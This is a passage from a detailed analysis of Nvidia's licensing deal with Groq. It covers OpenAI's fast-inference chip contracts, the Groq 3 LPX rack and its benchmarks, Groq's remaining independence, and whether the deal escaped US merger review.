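Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first result of the contract. It produces more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, according to the companies' own figure, which The Energy Mag repeated. At that speed, a program that needs twenty 500-token answers would wait ten seconds for them, compared with 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second. But Codex-Spark is a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and smaller models run faster on any chip, so only part of the speed comes from Cerebras.

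Artificial Analysis has independently tested gpt-oss-120b, the open model that Cerebras offers to its own cloud customers. Cerebras ran it 2.7 times as fast as Fireworks did on GPUs in April, and 5.6 times as fast as Databricks did in August. Cerebras advertises speeds up to 15 times those of leading GPU systems on open models, and says its chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200. The gain in speed is much smaller than the gain in bandwidth, which shows that once a chip can read a model's weights this quickly, other steps, such as calculation and communication between chips, take up most of the time.

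OpenAI does not always choose Cerebras for its fastest products. In September 2026 it introduced an "Ultrafast" mode for its GPT-6.1 Sol model and ran it on Nvidia GPUs, according to a CNBC report cited in 杨's article *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Cerebras's shares fell 20% that week. Altman then wrote on X that Cerebras was a close partner and that the two companies were still working together on speed.

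Citi's analysts thought it was too early to draw conclusions. They said AI labs first launch their newest models on in-house chips and later move them to outside hardware such as Cerebras's cloud. Nvidia's GPUs are not strictly in-house chips, but OpenAI already had many of them, and adapting a new model to a very different chip probably takes time. A few days earlier, the same Chinese site had reported that OpenAI was planning a $500 "Pro Max" plan with its fastest Codex service, possibly on Cerebras hardware. Even so, the launch of Ultrafast shows that OpenAI considers GPUs fast enough for at least one product it markets for its speed.

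### The Nvidia capacity and Groq 3 LPX

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would use 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that Nvidia was preparing a new chip for faster processing and that OpenAI had agreed to become one of its largest customers.

Most of OpenAI's 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity will probably be Nvidia GPUs, with an unknown share of Groq-based chips. "Dedicated" means only that the capacity is for inference, so the two reports together don't establish that OpenAI ordered 3 gigawatts of Groq-based chips. Nvidia's GPUs also do inference and already ran most of OpenAI's. Nvidia designed its Groq-based racks to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

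The evidence that OpenAI ordered Groq 3 LPX is the Journal's report, which appeared before Nvidia announced the product under that name. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the order or named a model that runs on the racks. It can't have used them on a large scale for long, because they entered full production only in late August, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*. The Ultrafast launch a month later doesn't show whether OpenAI uses the racks, because CNBC named only GPUs and a short news report could easily leave out a second chip working beside them.

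If the Journal was right, OpenAI agreed to buy Groq's technology from Nvidia about two months after Groq licensed it. Unlike Groq, Nvidia had the designers of the next chip, the money to make it in volume and its own GPUs for prefill.

### How the purchases compare

OpenAI's other two chip suppliers matter less for speed. AMD's GPUs keep a model's weights in HBM, so they face the same limit on speed per user as Nvidia's. OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, developed with the chipmaker Broadcom, might be faster. When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June 2026, it said early tests showed "performance per watt substantially better than current state-of-the-art". That is mainly a claim about running costs, since a chip can produce many tokens per watt by serving large batches in which each user waits longer.

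| Supplier | Announced size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 750 megawatts through 2028, with an option for 1.25 gigawatts more through 2030 | Wafer-sized chips with SRAM |
| Nvidia | 3 gigawatts for inference | Probably mostly GPUs, reportedly with some Groq-based chips |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts over five years | GPUs |
| Broadcom | "Gigawatt scale", over several generations | OpenAI's own inference chip |

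These figures measure electrical power, which limits how many chips OpenAI can run but not how fast each user gets an answer. Ignoring the power for servers and cooling, 750 megawatts would run 750,000 B200 GPUs at one kilowatt each. If each GPU served one user with the 70-billion-weight model discussed earlier, memory bandwidth would limit that user to 112 tokens per second, and all the GPUs together to 84 million. With 32 users on each GPU, each user would get up to 65 tokens per second, and the total would rise to almost 1.6 billion. In either case, doubling the power would double the number of users and the total output, but would not speed up each user's answer.

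Increasing speed per user requires different chips or a different way of running them, so the smallest contract in the table can matter most for speed. The power figures may not be strictly comparable, because one company may count only the computers and another the whole building.

These capacity figures allow a rough check of one Reuters source's estimate that OpenAI needed new hardware for about 10% of its future inference. The Cerebras contract makes up 20% of the combined Cerebras and Nvidia capacity, or about 8% if AMD's six gigawatts are included. Some of AMD's chips may be used for training instead, and some of Nvidia's may be Groq-based, so the share of fast chips could be higher. Even without a Groq deal, OpenAI still seems to have bought about as much fast computing as the source said it needed.

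### What losing Groq cost OpenAI

OpenAI probably lost no speed when its talks with Groq ended. Cerebras ran gpt-oss-120b almost four times as fast as Groq in August 2026. At the start of the year, Groq could have delivered only its old chip in quantity, and Nvidia is now selling the design meant to improve on it. This judgment would change if Groq's third-generation chip ran one of OpenAI's own models faster than Cerebras does, but OpenAI could then buy that chip from Nvidia.

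The effect on timing is harder to judge. OpenAI had Codex-Spark running on Cerebras chips within two months of the license, so its first fast product was hardly late. But Cerebras then delivered only a small part of the capacity it had promised, and a second supplier might have let OpenAI offer fast answers to more people during 2026. Groq was not an obvious candidate, because it lacked the data center space to serve its existing customers. It had also fallen behind on its previous chip and would have had to finish and finance the newer one alone, so Nvidia may well have brought the newer chip to market sooner than Groq could have. Groq's internal schedule and any delivery dates it offered OpenAI would show whether that is right.

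No public figure shows whether losing Groq made OpenAI pay more. Feldman's and Ross's dates suggest that the term sheet with Cerebras came before Nvidia's proposal to Groq. If it did, and if it set the price of the first 750 megawatts, losing Groq can't have raised that price. Nor can it raise the price of the optional 1.25 gigawatts if the contract fixes it. OpenAI is more likely to have to pay extra for the Groq-based chips, because Nvidia now sets their price and Groq might have charged less. Measuring the difference would require Groq's last offer to OpenAI and the price OpenAI agreed with Nvidia, each per token at the same speed.

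OpenAI's most plausible loss was bargaining power. Before December 24, it could play two independent makers of SRAM-heavy chips off against each other and against Nvidia. Afterwards, Groq was no longer a credible long-term supplier, and its design was part of the product range of Nvidia, which was OpenAI's largest supplier and would soon be a major shareholder.

OpenAI still has bargaining power, though. It provides a third of Cerebras's revenue, and the fall in Cerebras's shares over Ultrafast shows that investors take seriously the possibility that OpenAI will buy elsewhere. That possibility also hurts OpenAI, because a lower share price reduces the value of its Cerebras warrants. Jalapeño and AMD's GPUs give OpenAI alternatives for work in which speed per user matters less. If its bargaining position did deteriorate, later contracts should have higher prices or stricter commitments than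 those Cerebras accepted in 2025.

Nvidia strengthened its position again on December 1, 2026, when it and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration in which Nvidia's GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras's machines handle decode. Cerebras planned to offer the combination in its own cloud before the end of the year, and deployments in customers' data centers had already begun. The two companies still compete to supply chips for decode, where Nvidia has Groq 3 LPX. But a customer that chooses Cerebras for decode may now buy Nvidia's GPUs as part of the same system, which, as Prior pointed out, is better for Nvidia than losing the whole workload. OpenAI has not said whether it will use the combined system. If it does, buying more from Cerebras would do less to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

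Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its revenue target for the fourth quarter. Its annualized revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion since September. Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% the next day because investors doubted that OpenAI would keep buying as planned. If OpenAI has ordered more computing than its customers will pay for, it has little immediate need for another supplier of fast chips. If it exercises its option on the extra 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras, demand for fast answers has probably outgrown the first order, and an independent Groq would have been worth having. If it lets the option lapse, either demand was weak or Nvidia's chips were good enough.

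## What Nvidia built and what remained of Groq

Nvidia announced Groq 3 LPX on March 16, 2026, less than 12 weeks after Groq announced the license. The product is a rack of LPUs that speeds up decode for a rack of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Groq has since become a cloud company and plans to install these racks in its own data centers.

### The rack

A Groq 3 LPX rack holds 256 LPUs of a model called LP30. Each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, a little over twice as much as Groq's first LPU, and reads it at 150 terabytes per second. Nvidia gives the rack's total bandwidth as 40 petabytes (40,000 terabytes) per second. Like the older chip, the LP30 has no HBM.

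Nvidia sells the rack as an optional addition to Vera Rubin NVL72, its rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The table compares both racks with a rack of Groq's first LPUs.

| | Groq's first rack | Groq 3 LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 LPUs | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Memory for weights and caches | 17 gigabytes of SRAM | 128 gigabytes of SRAM | 20,700 gigabytes of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) | 5.8 | 40 | 1.6 |

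The LPX rack can read its memory 25 times as fast as the GPU rack, but it holds less than 1% as much data. At one byte per weight, the 70-billion-weight model that took nine of Groq's old racks would fit into one LPX rack with 58 gigabytes to spare. A model with a trillion weights would still need eight racks. The LP30 can't use number formats smaller than one byte, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*, so it can't store each weight in half a byte, as Nvidia's GPUs can. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) questioned whether the memory would be enough for the largest models, since a full rack has less than a single high-end GPU.

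### How LPUs and GPUs share the work

Nvidia gets around the shortage of memory by leaving the KV caches on the GPUs. Each layer of a language model has two main steps. In the attention step, the model uses the KV cache to relate the newest token to the earlier ones. In the feed-forward step, it multiplies the result by large blocks of weights, which make up most of the weights in a big model. The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model are alternative feed-forward blocks.

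Every user has a separate KV cache, so serving more users at once does little to make attention more efficient. But all users share the feed-forward weights. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that this difference makes it worthwhile to run the two steps on different chips. Once the GPUs have processed the user's input, the two racks produce each token as follows, according to Nvidia:

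1. The GPUs carry out the attention step of a layer, using the KV caches in their HBM.
2. They send the results, a set of numbers for each user, to the LPX rack.
3. The LPUs multiply these numbers by the feed-forward weights in their SRAM.
4. The LPUs send their results back, and the GPUs start on the next layer.

After the last layer, the model produces the next token and the cycle repeats. The feed-forward step suits the LPU's fixed schedule because the step's calculations have the same form every time, whereas the KV cache used in attention grows with each token.

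The constant exchange between the racks could easily use up the time saved. To produce 400 tokens per second without speculative decoding, a model with 60 such layers has only about 42 microseconds per layer. Both calculations and both trips between the racks have to fit into that time. Patel and colleagues warn that this traffic can become the bottleneck. As a remedy, they describe dividing the users into groups so that the GPUs can work on one group while the LPUs work on another.

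In the LPX rack, many LPUs share each layer and must combine their results. The compiler schedules these transfers in advance, as it did on Groq's first chip. An LPU can also send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still calculating the rest, so it spends less time waiting.

Customers can also divide the work in simpler ways, as Nvidia describes in a later technical post. The GPUs can do only the prefill and pass the KV cache to the LPUs for all of the decode. Usami and colleagues had modeled this combination with an A100 and Groq's old rack. The LPUs can instead run a small draft model for speculative decoding, while the GPUs run the large model that checks its predictions. Only the draft tokens then have to travel between the racks.

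### Nvidia's performance claims and the first independent test

Nvidia's main claim is that LPX and Vera Rubin together produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 NVL72, a rack of older Blackwell GPUs. The figure applies to a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights and 400,000 tokens of context, at 400 tokens per second for each user. On its product page, Nvidia labels this figure as projected performance that may change.

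These conditions favor the new system. A GPU rack can reach 400 tokens per second per user only by serving few users at a time, which wastes most of its computing power. The advantage would be smaller at ordinary chat speeds, where GPUs can serve many users at once. The comparison also counts any improvement from Blackwell to Rubin GPUs as part of LPX's advantage. Comparing Vera Rubin with and without LPX, at the same total power, would better show what Groq's technology adds.

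Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, presented a chart of this kind in March. According to More Than Moore, it showed that Rubin GPUs would reach 800 to 1,000 tokens per second per user only with LPUs added. Nvidia expected some customers to pay $100 or more per million tokens for such speeds. Groq charged $0.61 per million for Llama 3.3 70B, a much smaller model. Nvidia's related claim of up to ten times more "revenue opportunity" therefore depends on how many customers will pay a very high price for speed.

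In August, Artificial Analysis made the first independent measurement of an LPX system, running Gemma 4 31B, an open dense model with 31 billion weights. It measured 3,431 tokens per second with an input of 100,000 tokens and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer input did not slow the system down. At either speed, a 5,000-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds. Artificial Analysis and Nvidia found no loss of quality in the answers.

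If each weight takes one byte, a single Rubin GPU could run this model at no more than about 710 tokens per second for one user, according to the bandwidth formula. Nvidia says LPX is four times as fast as the nearest alternative platform, which would put that platform at about 850 tokens per second.

Some of the speed probably comes from speculative decoding. In Nvidia's own test with coding problems, the median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, but a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,500. An LPU takes a fixed time for each pass through a model, so its speed should not vary between problems unless a draft model predicts some answers better than others.

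The test supports Nvidia's claim of high speed but gives little information about cost. Artificial Analysis measured how fast a system in Nvidia's own data center answered one user. More Than Moore mentions one analyst's unconfirmed estimate that an LP30 draws 600 watts. At that power, a full rack serving a single user at 3,431 tokens per second would use about 45 joules per token. A GPU serving a large batch needs 1.5 joules or less per token for a model twice the size, so LPX would have to serve many users at once to approach that efficiency.

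The test also does not show how well LPX works with very large models, the main use Nvidia promotes it for. Gemma's weights fill only a quarter of one rack. Nvidia has published a speed curve for a model with two trillion weights, but the curve is a projection for an enlarged version of gpt-oss-120b. Jon Peddie Research, a chip industry analysis firm, concluded that the larger test would be the system's economics and its integration with Vera Rubin at production scale.

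### How much Groq had already designed

Groq had probably designed nearly all of the LP30 before the deal. Patel and colleagues wrote that the chip "has no Nvidia design involvement", and ServeTheHome called the chips "off-the-shelf LPUs". Designing and testing a new processor normally takes years, but Nvidia presented this one 82 days after the license. The chip's features also match those in Groq's 2020 and 2022 papers, including the compiler's fixed schedule and the method of synchronizing the chips' clocks.

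Groq's second-generation chip failed and never shipped, according to Patel and colleagues. The links between the chips could not reach their advertised speed of 112 gigabits per second, a fault that appears to be fixed in the LP30. More Than Moore reports that Groq had been preparing its next chip for manufacture before the deal and had missed deadlines set by Ross.

Ross told Liu that adapting the second-generation chip would have taken as long as starting on the third. That is compatible with the second-generation chip being faulty, since a faulty chip is hardly worth adapting. But the engineers could not have shown the third generation in March if they had started it only after joining Nvidia.

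Nvidia contributed more to the rest of the system. It supplied the GPUs and Dynamo, the software that divides the work between them and the LPUs. It also changed the LPU rack. The version it showed in March had 32 trays of eight LPUs each, which Patel and colleagues considered very close to Groq's own server design. By August each tray was twice as tall and held 16 LPUs, according to StorageReview. Nvidia describes the GPU and LPU racks as "co-designed", which accurately describes how they work together but is misleading about the LPU itself.

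Groq had chosen Samsung, one of its investors, to make its chips, and the LP30 uses Samsung's 4-nanometer process. Nvidia's GPUs need HBM and manufacturing capacity at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, both of which are in short supply. LPX needs neither, so Nvidia can sell it without making fewer GPUs.

Nvidia has made the LPU a regular part of its product plans. The LP35, due in 2027, adds the 4-bit number format, and the LP40, due in 2028, will use NVLink, the connection between Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect the LP40 to move to TSMC and to be the first LPU that Nvidia designs together with its own chips. Nvidia stopped promoting Rubin CPX, a GPU designed for prefill that it had announced only in September 2025. When reporters asked about it in March, the company said it was concentrating on LPUs.

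### Production, customers and revenue

On August 24, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that LPX was in full production. Huang had promised shipments in the third quarter or the second half of the year, so this was on schedule. However, Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early*, which relies on Taiwanese news reports, described the shipments as ahead of schedule. It also named Foxconn as the only supplier of the trays.

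Nvidia said Nebius, a cloud company, was the first to adopt the rack. Nebius planned to offer it through Token Factory, its service for running models, and Groq planned to be among the next to adopt it. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* also lists CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as first customers, but Nvidia's announcement does not support this. Two days later Nvidia named both companies as users of other Vera Rubin products, so Techzine may have confused those products with the rack. OpenAI's reported order remains unconfirmed.

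"Full production" means that factories are making the racks in quantity, but it does not show how many customers have received them or are using them to serve paying users. Nvidia has published plans from Nebius and Groq, but not the number of racks delivered.

Sales are also hard to judge. Nvidia (2026) listed LPX among its achievements in its results for the quarter to July but did not report LPX revenue separately. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the following quarter, so LPX sales of $1 billion would have been less than 1% of the total. Huang suggested in March that LPUs could make up as much as 25% of the chips in an installation, but Nvidia has not prescribed a ratio, and customers who don't need very fast answers can leave LPUs out.

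### Four tests of Groq's independence

In December 2025 Groq said it would "continue to operate as an independent company", and it still called itself independent in June 2026. The claim can be tested in four ways:

- Ownership: Nvidia does not hold enough shares, or special rights, to control the company.
- Management: Groq's executives answer to its own board and not to Nvidia.
- Products: Groq develops what it sells.
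- Ability to compete: Groq can take business from Nvidia, and could continue to do so if Nvidia refused to deal with it.

### Ownership and management

As far as outsiders can tell, Groq passes the test of ownership. In June 2026 Groq (2026) announced a $650 million funding round led by two existing investors, Disruptive and Infinitum. They had agreed to fill the round if others declined, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion and took its top engineers*. So investors who had just received cash from the Nvidia deal reinvested some of it in Groq. The $650 million was less than 4% of the $17 billion Nvidia had agreed to pay.

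In August, Groq (2026) announced another $350 million funding round, again led by Disruptive, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (2026) reported that Nvidia had joined the round, but Groq called Nvidia's participation "planned" and said the round still had to close. Groq did not specify how much Nvidia would invest, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026). Even if Nvidia invested the whole $350 million, it would get no more than 10% of the company. A stake of that size does not normally bring control. An investor can still negotiate a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, but the terms of this round are private.

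The Next Web pointed out that the $3.5 billion valuation of what remained of Groq was about half the company's $6.9 billion valuation in September 2025. But Groq's shareholders had received billions of dollars from Nvidia in between, so they had not lost half their money. If the new valuation included the $1 billion of new funding and Groq still had all of it in cash, investors valued the rest of the company at about $2.5 billion.

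The investors in Groq's August round may not have bought shares in the company that Nvidia paid. Groq LLC announced the round, whereas Nvidia's accounts record a payment to Groq, Inc. Groq also called the round a Series A, which is usually a startup's first major round, although it had raised several before. The shareholders may have moved the cloud business into a new company, in which case the patents could belong to either one. Groq, Inc. still controlled the brand in late August, since Nvidia named it in an announcement that month as the licensor of the names "Groq" and "LPU".

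Groq also has its own management, but Edwards, the chief executive it had announced, no longer held the post by the time of the June funding round. Adam Winter, who had joined in 2024 to run the international business, took over, at first on an interim basis. In August, The Next Web identified a co-founder, Doug Wightman, as chief executive, but Groq's June announcement and its company page, *From silicon to cloud*, name Winter.

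Alex Davis of Disruptive chairs Groq. Its new heads of operations, technology and products previously worked at companies such as xAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none came from Nvidia. Replacing the chief executive within about six months suggests the company was unsettled after the deal, but nothing suggests Nvidia chose Winter.

### GroqCloud and the end of chip design

GroqCloud continued to operate, as Groq had promised. The number of developers with access grew from two million in September 2025 to more than five million in June 2026 and six million in August. Groq had 13 data centers in North America, Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, with a capacity of 54 megawatts. It planned to reach more than 200 megawatts in 2027.

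These figures are a poor measure of how well the business is doing. In 2025 GroqCloud had more than $40 million in revenue and more than $64 million in expenses, according to investor documents cited by Sacra. Divided among about two million developers, that revenue comes to roughly $20 each for the year. Adding many users can increase such losses if most of them pay little or nothing. Groq's funding announcements do not give cloud revenue for 2026.

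Groq also did not mention its December 2025 partnership with the US Department of Energy in those announcements. It is unclear whether the partnership led to any work or continued under the new management.

Groq has not formally announced that it has stopped designing chips. According to its company page, Sinclair Schuller, the chief technology officer, leads teams developing the "software & hardware inference stack". But "hardware" could mean servers and networks, and Groq described no new chip of its own in its 2026 announcements. In June it claimed to have the only engineering team with experience operating LPUs at scale, which is a different skill from designing them.

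Groq's next hardware will come from Nvidia. Groq plans to install both Groq 3 LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 with Dell's help. In August it became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, which means it builds and runs data centers to Nvidia's standards. It also plans to offer clusters of Nvidia hardware for training, which the first LPU was not meant for.

Groq therefore only partly passes the test of products. It runs its own cloud service and still has its old LPUs, but the chips it is adding are Nvidia products. This makes Groq a different kind of company from the one investors valued at $6.9 billion, though not necessarily a weak business, since many successful cloud companies design no chips.

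### Whether Groq can still compete with Nvidia

Groq still competes with Nvidia in a limited sense, because a customer who runs a model on Groq's old LPUs may need fewer Nvidia GPUs. But each LPX rack Groq adds will be a sale for Nvidia. As Groq expands, it will compete mainly with other clouds that buy the same equipment, such as Nebius. Its experience with LPUs may give it a head start, though this will shrink as its rivals learn to run the racks.

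Nvidia would also have considerable power over Groq. It sets the price of the racks and decides who receives them first. If it invests as planned, it will be Groq's shareholder and supplier and hold a license to its name. The Next Web argued that the investment costs Nvidia very little and gives it a friendly, dependent supplier of inference capacity. Groq could reduce this dependence by buying from AMD or Cerebras, but it would have to adapt its service to their chips, and its growth plans center on Nvidia's chips.

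Groq could also compete by licensing its designs to one of Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia is the only licensee Groq named in its 2026 funding announcements, but companies often keep licenses confidential, so there may be others. A new licensee would probably want the LP30 design, which Groq may or may not be free to license.

It is unclear whether the deal made Groq dependent on Nvidia. Before Huang proposed a license, Groq was already losing money on its cloud, its second chip had failed, and Ross wanted to buy about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. Patel and colleagues argue that LPUs alone are too expensive for serving large numbers of users. If Groq had stayed independent, it might still have combined its LPUs with Nvidia's GPUs, with Nvidia as its most important supplier.

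Without the deal, Groq would have owned the next LPU, the LP30, and employed the people who designed it. The LP30 was in full production eight months after the deal and ran Gemma faster than any other hardware Artificial Analysis had tested. If Groq had managed to bring it to market by itself, Nvidia would have faced a competitor with a much better chip than the one Groq was selling in December 2025.

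## Whether the deal was a merger under competition law

Groq used to sell an alternative to Nvidia's chips and now plans to buy Nvidia's racks. A merger could have had the same result, but US law treats mergers and licenses differently. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before they complete certain deals, even if those deals are harmless. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, including those that don't require notification.

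### Whether Nvidia had to file

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce both laws. Under the HSR Act, companies planning certain mergers or acquisitions must notify both agencies and then wait before closing the deal. The wait is normally 30 days, but it can last many months if the agencies demand more documents. In December 2025, the filing threshold was $126.4 million, and Nvidia agreed to pay Groq more than 130 times that amount.

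However, the act covers only purchases of shares, other ownership interests and assets. The FTC office that administers the rules has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, whatever it costs. Hiring people, even key employees, does not count either. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026), a law firm article, sets out both positions and concludes that the Groq deal could go ahead without a filing.

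The FTC's staff treat an exclusive license as the purchase of an asset if it lets only the buyer, and not even the owner, make, use and sell the invention. A 2013 rule for medicines also covers some licenses that leave the owner limited rights, but there is no such rule for chips. So Nvidia might have avoided a filing even with a license that shut out every other company except Groq.

Nvidia almost certainly did not make an HSR filing. HSF Kramer inferred from the deal's structure that the companies "apparently" did not file. HSR filings are confidential, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence, but the timing also suggests there was no filing. Ross said Groq had the money about three weeks after the idea of a deal came up, which is shorter than the normal waiting period. The agencies can end that period early, but they publish the companies' names when they do.

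### What section 7 prohibits

Section 7 bans acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" means the government has to show only that harm is reasonably likely in some market, not that prices have already risen. It can sue after a deal has closed, and HSF Kramer notes that the agencies often challenge deals too small to require a filing.

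The government would first have to show that Nvidia acquired an asset. The FTC staff's view of non-exclusive licenses concerns filings and does not bind a court applying section 7. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal court held that "assets" in section 7 is a broad term and that a company can acquire assets through a license. That case involved exclusive rights to distribute films on television, so a court would have to go further to treat a non-exclusive license and a group of new employees as acquired assets.

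The government could instead sue under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts that unreasonably restrain trade and conduct that unlawfully maintains a monopoly. Neither ban requires an acquisition, but the Act is harder to use than section 7 of the Clayton Act because the government generally has to prove more than a likely loss of competition.

Critics of the deal claim that Groq was a competitor, that Nvidia took over Groq's ability to compete, and that the companies structured the deal to escape review. The first two claims matter most under section 7, because a deal can harm competition regardless of why the companies chose its structure.

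### Was Groq a competitor?

LPUs and GPUs both run language models, so a company that buys one kind of chip needs fewer of the other. In a March 2026 letter, Senators Warren and Blumenthal called Groq "an emerging competitive threat" to Nvidia. They cited a Groq investor who said in 2024 that customers found Groq's chips much faster and cheaper than anything from Nvidia, and Groq's claim that its chips were up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Neither is strong evidence, because the investor had a financial interest in Groq and the tenfold advantage disappears when a GPU serves many users at once.

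Groq's sales were tiny. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the squares. If two companies merge, the total rises by twice the product of their shares. Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, an increase of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market creates a presumption that the merger is illegal.

If Nvidia had 90% of the market, a rival would need a share of only about 0.56% to reach that threshold, because 2 × 90 × 0.56 is roughly 100. Groq had annual revenue of about $100 million, so it would have had that share only if the whole market was worth less than $18 billion a year. Nvidia's profit alone was $120 billion in the year to January 2026. So in a market for all AI chips, Groq's share was below 0.1% and the increase was less than 15 points.

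The government could instead define a narrower market for very fast inference. Groq would matter more there, since Cerebras, the leading specialist, had total revenue of only $510 million in 2025. But the argument for such a market is that ordinary GPUs are too slow for some customers. If that is true, Nvidia may have had only a small share of it before the deal, and its dominance in GPUs would count for less.

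A better argument is that Groq might have become a competitor to Nvidia. The 2023 guidelines also cover deals that remove a likely future rival or protect a dominant company from a new threat. The LP30, which Groq had nearly finished designing before the deal, is the best evidence that Groq could have become a rival. Nvidia was also willing to pay billions for a company with so little revenue, which suggests that it saw great potential in the technology, though it may have seen a useful product for itself rather than a threat.

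Groq might still have failed on its own, since it was losing money and its second chip had never shipped. The government would have to show that Groq could probably have financed the LP30, gotten it manufactured, and found buyers for it. OpenAI would have been an important customer, so the reported talks are relevant, but Reuters did not report how close the companies were to a contract.

Nvidia still competes with AMD and Google, and with Cerebras, which was already faster than Groq, so it is hard to argue that Nvidia can now raise the price of inference in general. But customers who need very fast answers have fewer choices, mainly Cerebras and a few smaller startups such as SambaNova.

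Nvidia told Reuters that Groq's technology was highly complementary to its own product plans. The LPX rack supports that description, because it speeds up part of the work while GPUs do the rest. But the two companies' products could also compete, because Groq's old racks ran whole models without GPUs and customers could choose them instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia's claim would be more convincing if its documents from December 2025 described Groq mainly as a supplier of a missing part.

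### Did Groq's ability to compete pass to Nvidia?

Groq still owns its technology as far as outsiders can tell, and it may license the technology to others. It also runs its own cloud. The Next Web noted that antitrust law generally focuses on whether control of a company has changed hands. Nvidia has no known control over Groq, and the engineers it hired are free to leave.

These facts rebut the claim that Nvidia bought Groq, but they don't show whether Groq can still design a competitive chip. Groq lost most of the people who could design one, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names the workforce as a main source of the deal's value. The Next Web concluded that Nvidia's defense can be entirely true even though Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

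Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, reached a similar view within days of the announcement. Rasgon wrote in a note quoted by CNBC that the non-exclusive license might "keep the fiction of competition alive" while Groq's leaders and presumably its technical staff moved to Nvidia. The senators later used the phrase in their letter. Rasgon was judging the risk that regulators would object and had no inside knowledge of why Nvidia chose a license.

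The evidence for this claim is strong on chip design. The best counterargument is that Nvidia's rivals can still license Groq's patents, but it would be more convincing if one of them had done so and built a successful LPU.

### Was the structure meant to avoid review?

Under 16 CFR 801.90, the agencies must disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the HSR Act, and apply the act to the substance of the deal. In one example from the FTC (2010), the owner of twenty hardware stores sells them to one buyer under five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is too small to require a filing, but the companies must file because the contracts are treated as a single $60 million sale.

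The agencies have rarely enforced the rule. HSF Kramer describes the main cases:

- In the late 1980s, several investors had a bank buy shares on their behalf, so that their own holdings stayed below the threshold. Donald Trump, one of them, paid $750,000 to settle in 1988.
- Beazer, a British construction company, used a partnership with two financial institutions to buy shares in the US company Koppers without filing. It paid $760,000 in 1992.
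- Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical business before its financial year ended in March 2016. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single nonvoting share, while a company created for the purpose held the voting shares. Canon took control after the agencies cleared the deal that December. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each.

After the Canon case, FTC staff reduced the rule to a simple test of whether the benefit that led the companies to choose a structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. If so, the structure is an avoidance device, even if the companies had a legitimate reason to hurry. A benefit unrelated to the filing, such as a lower tax bill, is acceptable. Under the FTC's original explanation of the rule, other reasons for a structure are also relevant, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC explains how it determines whether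 a transaction is structured*.

This test could be a problem for Nvidia. Ross recalled Huang saying that they should "move really fast", and the deal closed within weeks, which left no time for a 30-day wait. If Nvidia chose a license because it was quicker, part of the benefit came from avoiding the filing, as it did for Toshiba.

If Nvidia had bought Groq's assets instead of licensing its technology, it would have had to make a filing. It would also have received the same tax deduction for goodwill, and it could have left out Groq's loss-making cloud business and old products, so neither consideration explains why it chose a license. With the license, Nvidia gave up ownership of the patents and the right to keep rivals from using them, which is a lot to concede in a $17 billion deal.

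Nvidia also had reasons to dislike merger reviews. Its purchase of Mellanox took 13 months, and China approved it only with conditions. In September 2025, three months before the Groq deal, China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated those conditions. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli software company, took eight months in 2024 because of reviews in the European Union and the United States.

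The deal's structure also has innocent explanations. Groq needed rights to its own technology to keep its cloud running, and exclusivity may have been worth little to Nvidia once it had the engineers. Nvidia may also have wanted to move quickly because competitors were releasing fast chips of their own. Still, avoiding a long merger review was probably at least one of its reasons. Internal emails or drafts of the contract could settle this, especially if an early draft was for a purchase.

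Even proof of that purpose might not be enough, because once the agencies disregard a device, the remaining deal must still be one that the HSR Act covers. The FTC wrote of the Canon case that companies risk penalties if a restructured deal "still results in an acquisition". Canon ended up owning Toshiba's medical business, and the buyer in the hardware example owns twenty stores. Nvidia has a non-exclusive license and new employees, and no known agreement gives it control of Groq later. The act covers neither non-exclusive licenses nor hiring, and it isn't obvious that it covers the two combined.

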